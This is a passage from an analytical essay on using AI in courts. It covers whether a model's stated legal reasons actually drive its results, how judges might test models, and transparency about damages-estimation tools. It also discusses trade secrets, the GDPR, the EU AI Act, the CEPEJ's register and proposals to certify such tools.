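Ebrahimi Afrouzi maintains that those reasons would merely accompany a decision made by correlation. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also rejects the objection that human reasons are just brain activity too, because human reasoning does not reduce to brain activity in the way that a program's operations reduce to circuits. That claim about minds is disputed, but courts do not need to resolve it to ask whether a model's result depends on the legal reasons it gives.

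In experiments, GPT-4o's decisions changed with precedent and not with sympathy, which is how a judge who meant those reasons would behave. But Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning in favour of the other. Posner also doubts that the reasons models give produce their decisions.

A court could test this before using a model. In the hearing-loss case, it could swap the parties' names, reverse the order of their arguments and make the worker more likeable, none of which should change the result. It could also restore the old statute, or add proof that the employer had supplied ear protection, and the result should change. If a model passed many such tests, most of the objection from reasons would no longer apply, at least in cases that the law clearly settles.

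Someone would still have to take responsibility for the cases that the law does not settle. Posner accepts that some cases are close to a coin toss, and told the Chicago audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A society can question judges, criticise them and change how it appoints them, so it may reasonably want them to have the authority to make contested choices, even if a program's reasons are just as good. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* likewise questions the assumption that courts produce only results and justifications. A hearing, for example, also lets a grieving parent tell an official what happened.

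*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a compromise in which a language model helps to write the judgment while a human judge keeps control and takes responsibility. It is difficult to ensure that the judge really does keep control, because a busy family judge could easily sign a fluent draft after ten minutes, adopting reasons the judge had neither come up with nor tested. Courts could reduce this risk by having judges record a provisional decision and their main reason for it before they see the draft, much as one judge in the JurisData Analytics trial always decided first and checked afterwards.

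## Transparency, the right to contest a figure, and legal limits

A judge can keep full control of a decision and still take account of a figure that the parties know nothing about. Lawyers and regulators usually propose transparency as the remedy, but the word covers four separate things: whether anyone used a tool, which decisions it was trained on, how it produced the figure, and how often it is wrong.

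### What each kind of transparency is good for

Suppose a van hits a pedestrian, and a medical expert rates her suffering at 5 out of 7. She claims €30,000 for it. A tool estimates €20,000, well below the €27,500 midpoint of the Mornet guideline's range.

If the judge consulted the tool privately and awarded €20,000, the claimant may not realise there is anything to contest. Once she knows about the estimate, she can ask to see it, compare it with the guideline, and argue that the judge should value her injury from the evidence. But she still cannot explain why the estimate is so low.

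For that, the list of decisions would help. Suppose the estimate is the average of 150 past awards for suffering rated 5. Her lawyer reads the judgments and finds that in 60 of them the court had halved the award because the victim was partly at fault. Judges had valued the suffering at €25,000 on average in both groups, but for those 60 the database recorded only the €12,500 that the victims received. The tool's average was therefore

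(90 × €25,000 + 60 × €12,500) / 150 = €20,000.

The pedestrian was not at fault, so her lawyer can argue for at least €25,000 on the strength of the tool's own cases.

An explanation of a claimant's own figure would show which facts about her went into it. If someone entered one operation instead of four, she can correct the entry and ask for a new estimate. If the figure fell because she works part-time, she can reply that working hours have nothing to do with pain.

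She can also argue from the tool's error rates, without reading any past judgments or source code. Suppose that in tests on later cases, estimates for this rating were wrong by €7,000 on average and were too low two times out of three. She can then say that an award of €27,000 would be well within the tool's normal error, and that the judge should give the estimate little weight.

None of these kinds of information can replace the others. She would learn almost nothing about the error rate from the published source code, and an excellent test record would not show that someone had mistyped the number of operations. The error rate is probably the most useful for judging a tool as a whole.

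### Feature attribution

Developers often explain a figure by feature attribution, which divides it among the facts used to calculate it. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the model's average estimate and adds the facts of the case one at a time, in every possible order. Each fact's share is its average effect across all the orders.

If the average estimate is €14,000, adding the pedestrian's rating of 5 first raises it by €5,000, and then adding her long hospital stay raises it by €1,000. In the reverse order, the hospital stay adds €3,000 and the rating adds €3,000. SHAP averages the two orders, attributing €4,000 to the rating and €2,000 to the hospital stay, which together raise the estimate to €20,000.

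A SHAP explanation describes the model's arithmetic, and it can be accurate even when the model's method is indefensible. In the earlier example, a model fitted without the victim's sex gave part-time workers lower forecasts because more of them were women. SHAP would correctly attribute a €600 reduction to part-time work. It would not show that working hours were standing in for sex, or that neither is a legal reason to reduce an award for suffering. Nor would a SHAP value for hospital stays show that past judges gave weight to them, since the judges may have been responding to the operations that accompanied those stays.

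### Figures that only the judge has seen

French civil procedure already limits judges' use of material that a party has not had the chance to answer. Under article 16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges may rely on the parties' documents and explanations only if both sides have been able to debate them. They must also invite comments before relying on a legal point that neither side raised. Article 7 bars them from basing a decision on facts outside the debate.

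The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar principle to expert evidence in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997). After a young woman died following hospital treatment, a French court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed witnesses and read documents without involving her parents. The parents could comment on the finished report, but the European Court held that this was too late, because the report answered a technical question outside the French judges' knowledge and was likely to carry great weight with them.

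A damages estimate is much like that report. If the insurer files one as evidence, the pedestrian must receive a copy and can reply, but the rule doesn't entitle her to the database used to produce it.

The position is less clear if the judge runs the tool in chambers. Judges have always read case law without telling the parties which databases they searched, and using a search engine to find a precedent is ordinary legal research. The judge who found the Fort-de-France ruling in the mechanic's case probably did not need to hear further argument. But a judge who takes €20,000 from a chart of 150 awards is relying on a factual claim about how courts behave, and that claim may rest on a recording error. The Mornet guideline raises the same problem less seriously, because the parties can read it too, while an injured person is unlikely to have a subscription to the judge's software.

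The safest practice would be for the judge to disclose the estimate and the facts entered to produce it, and to give both sides a few days to respond. But it would be hard to detect when a judge had failed to do this. French judges are not allowed to cite a guideline as the reason for an award, so a judge who relied on an estimate has an incentive not to mention it.

### Trade secrets

Sellers have the most to lose from revealing their database and how their model works, because these are largely what they sell. French law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the business, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps by its owner to protect it. This protection is limited in a lawsuit, where a judge can first read a document containing the secret alone, order a summary, or restrict access to one person on each side and that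 person's lawyer.

The best-known dispute over a secret method concerned a recidivism score, so it is only loosely comparable to disputes over forecasts of court outcomes or damages. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's use of the COMPAS program in sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his score, but the company that made the program would not disclose how it weighted them. The court required a written warning about the program's limits, including its secrecy, and barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor.

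A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

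In an answer of that kind, the company could tell the pedestrian that a fourth operation would have raised the estimate to €23,000. She could use that information immediately, and the company would have disclosed very little. But the ruling concerned automated decisions, and most forecasts do not lead to one.

### Decisions by automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation, with safeguards such as human review.

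A decision can fall under the rule on automated decisions even if a person signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an insurer whose claims handlers nearly always offer the software's figure, but it would not apply to a judge who reads the file, hears the parties and writes reasons.

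France has a stricter rule for courts, which goes back to its 1978 data protection law. A court decision that involves assessing someone's conduct may not be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule does not include the word "solely", so it applies even if a human judge is involved in the decision. But it is narrow, plainly covering a score for a defendant's impulsiveness but not normally an estimate of damages for a broken leg.

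French law gives parties to online mediation or arbitration a clearer right to an explanation than they would have in court. Since 2019, these services may not rely solely on an algorithm. A service that uses one must tell the parties, obtain their express consent and, if a party asks, explain in detail how the algorithm processed the case.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which are listed in Annex III. As worded in CEPEJ's *2eme rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026), the list includes systems meant for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case. An estimator that a court gives its judges fits this description. The same entry covers similar uses in alternative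 dispute resolution.

The Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, from the high-risk category. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material or because it detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment. A program that told judges, after they had decided, that an award was unusually low might qualify, but one that suggested €20,000 beforehand probably would not. A system that profiles people can never qualify, and an estimate based on someone's health and earnings may well count as profiling.

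Tools that only lawyers or insurers use fall outside Annex III's entry on justice, because these users are not judicial authorities and do not normally act on behalf of one. The separate entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not payments to accident victims.

A system's classification depends on the purpose its developer gives it. A company that sold the same estimator to insurers and courts could therefore face the high-risk duties only for the version sold to courts. A court that adopted the insurers' version for its judges could become subject to the developer's duties itself. If an insurer filed its €20,000 estimate as evidence, a judge would see a figure from a system that never had to meet the high-risk requirements. This gap is considerable because insurers and law firms are the main buyers.

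Where the rules do apply, they will give the claimant some of what she needs. The court must tell people that it is using such a system, and anyone seriously affected by the decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The court must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The developer must document the training data, mainly for regulators, and publish instructions that state the system's accuracy. The claimant might find an overall accuracy figure there, but perhaps not one for suffering rated 5, and she would have no obvious right to see the 150 judgments.

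None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. The National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The regulation also allows developers of systems outside the high-risk class to process sensitive data, such as health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help a company that sells estimates to insurers, if the judgments still contain the information it needs.

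CEPEJ's *1er rapport de l'AIAB sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2025) argues that the Act takes too little account of how courts already govern themselves. It warns that prediction tools could indirectly press judges to conform to statistical patterns, and that unequal access to these tools could unbalance a trial. Unequal access is mostly a problem with lawyers' tools, which the high-risk rules do not cover.

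### The Council of Europe's charter and register

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, addressed the subject earlier, in the CEPEJ's non-binding 2018 charter. The charter has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security of data, transparency, and control by the user. It goes further than the AI Act in one respect, as it would let people object to AI processing of their case and have a court hear it directly. It allows for the possibility that trade secrets may rule out full technical openness, and suggests plain-language explanations and independent audits instead.

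The CEPEJ also keeps a public register of the tools that courts use. The English version of its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (June 2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Only two of the new tools are for predicting outcomes, compared with 33 for decision support in general. The CEPEJ had received no report of a fully automated decision without human supervision.

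A copy of the register from 19 February 2026, the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), lists four tools under outcome prediction:

- a website in Brescia, Italy, that guides users through selected local decisions on labour and business law;
- a project in Genoa and Pisa that identifies trends in rulings on divorce, non-financial losses and workplace bullying, so that judges can check their own decisions against them;
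- a system at the high court of Hainan, China, that extracts the key facts of a criminal case and drafts a judgment based on earlier ones, to make sentencing more uniform;
- a planned Bulgarian model that would find inconsistent rulings and draft decisions.

The Brescia site is closer to a guided search than a forecast, and the Bulgarian model did not yet exist. Only the Hainan system was both in use and producing something like a result for a pending case, but its entry gives no accuracy figure.

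The category is a poor guide to how common forecasting is. The register lists several similar tools under other categories, including Argentina's Prometea, which is intended to predict outcomes, and Split-Up, an Australian program from 1995 that suggests how divorcing couples should divide their property. LexIQ, a case law engine for Dutch prosecutors that the CEPEJ used as its example of prediction in its first report, is not among the four. More importantly, in 2024 the CEPEJ removed tools that only the private sector uses. The register therefore suggests that courts have adopted few forecasting tools, but it cannot show how often forecasts influence lawyers' advice or insurers' offers.

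Nothing so far proves that AI makes justice or court decisions fairer, according to the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). It reports that countries have no systematic way to collect data on the tools' effects, and that developers often pursue the technology for its own sake instead of starting from a clear problem. Many of the tools are part of courts' internal systems, so outsiders cannot examine them, which CEPEJ experts acknowledged could be a problem for transparency.

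### Italy and South Korea

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on the facts and evidence, and on the ruling. Until the AI Act fully applies, the Ministry of Justice must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. Article 13 requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients in clear and simple language about the AI systems they use.

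An Italian client should therefore learn that a forecast came from software. The law does not give the other side the same right. It also does not settle how closely a judge may follow an estimate before the decision stops being the judge's own. That is the difficult question in a busy court, where a judge could accept every figure the software produced and still formally have made every decision.

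In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged roadmap for AI whose stated tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. The roadmap is a plan rather than a statute, so the comparison with Italy is uneven. Still, it commits the Korean judiciary to using AI in decisions about people's liberty, while the Italian legislature mainly wanted to ensure that humans make such decisions.

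Choi and Oh argue that three constitutional principles should shape the Korean software from the start: punishment according to culpability, the duty to give reasons, and judicial independence. Before any court uses a tool, they want controlled access to court data and simple models combined with SHAP or a similar feature attribution method. Feature attribution would help catch an improper influence, such as a defendant's occupation, but it could not justify a sentence.

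One proposal is to predict guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence separately, which would make a forecast much easier to contest. A defendant who sees only "two years" cannot tell where the figure came from. If the forecast also shows that the figure is based on aggravated theft, the defendant can argue that the theft was not aggravated.

### Certifying private tools

These rules do little to help a law firm find out whether an estimator it buys is any good. Hyde and colleagues argue for outside evaluation because the companies know far more about their products than lawyers, litigants or the state do. Clients can rely on a lawyer's training and professional duties, but no comparable standard of competence governs software that does part of the lawyer's work. The researchers considered internal audits, voluntary certification and compulsory certification, and saw particular value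 in independent third-party review.

For criteria, they tried to turn the principles of the 2018 charter into things a laboratory could check. The main ones are:

- the integrity of the data that goes in;
- whether people can understand how the tool processes it;
- whether the results are relevant.

Together these should make it possible to trace a figure back to the judgments behind it, as the pedestrian's lawyer needed to do. But the relevance of results needs a stricter definition, and a certifier should also compare the tool's estimates with later awards. The project produced a risk analysis model and a plan for evaluating such tools, which the researchers describe as the first of its kind and open to improvement.

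Quiniou's (2020) feasibility study for the CEPEJ, *Mise en place éventuelle d'un mécanisme de certification*, described certification at three levels: the learning method, the data and the results. Programs that follow written rules are fairly easy to certify because an auditor can read the rules. Machine learning is much harder to certify, and a system that keeps changing needs continuous checks because a certificate issued before a model is refitted is weak evidence about the new version. Quiniou also warned that a demanding certificate, especially a compulsory one, could keep new companies out of the market. The costs would fall hardest on small firms, while a voluntary scheme would let the weakest products stay on the market without a certificate.

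France already offers optional certification for online dispute resolution platforms, including those that use algorithms. The government said in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale that this was partly meant to build users' trust. Under the AI Act, by contrast, developers of high-risk systems for courts will check their own compliance without an outside body, so the resulting CE mark does not show that a system has been independently tested.

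Certification is also risky because people trust it. If the insurer can say that its €20,000 figure comes from a certified tool, the pedestrian has to argue against the certification as well as the figure, even though the certification might mean only that the software sorts judgments correctly. In the experiment by the École nationale de la magistrature and the Grenoble researchers, a statistical report influenced judges in a divorce case even without certification.

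This objection is good against a simple pass mark but much weaker against a certificate that reports the test results. If the certificate stated that half of later awards for suffering rated 5 differed from the estimate by more than €6,000, the pedestrian could quote it against the insurer. The certificate should also name the types of dispute it covers, so that an insurer could not use certification based on whiplash claims to support an estimate for a brain injury. It should lapse when the company refits the model.

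The Cour de cassation (2025) prefers to develop its own tools, partly because it can more easily guarantee their reliability and transparency, but insurers and law firms will keep buying commercial ones. Courts could encourage better testing without waiting for a certification law. When a party files an estimate, the judge could ask for the tool's error rate in similar cases and give the figure little weight if the party cannot supply one.
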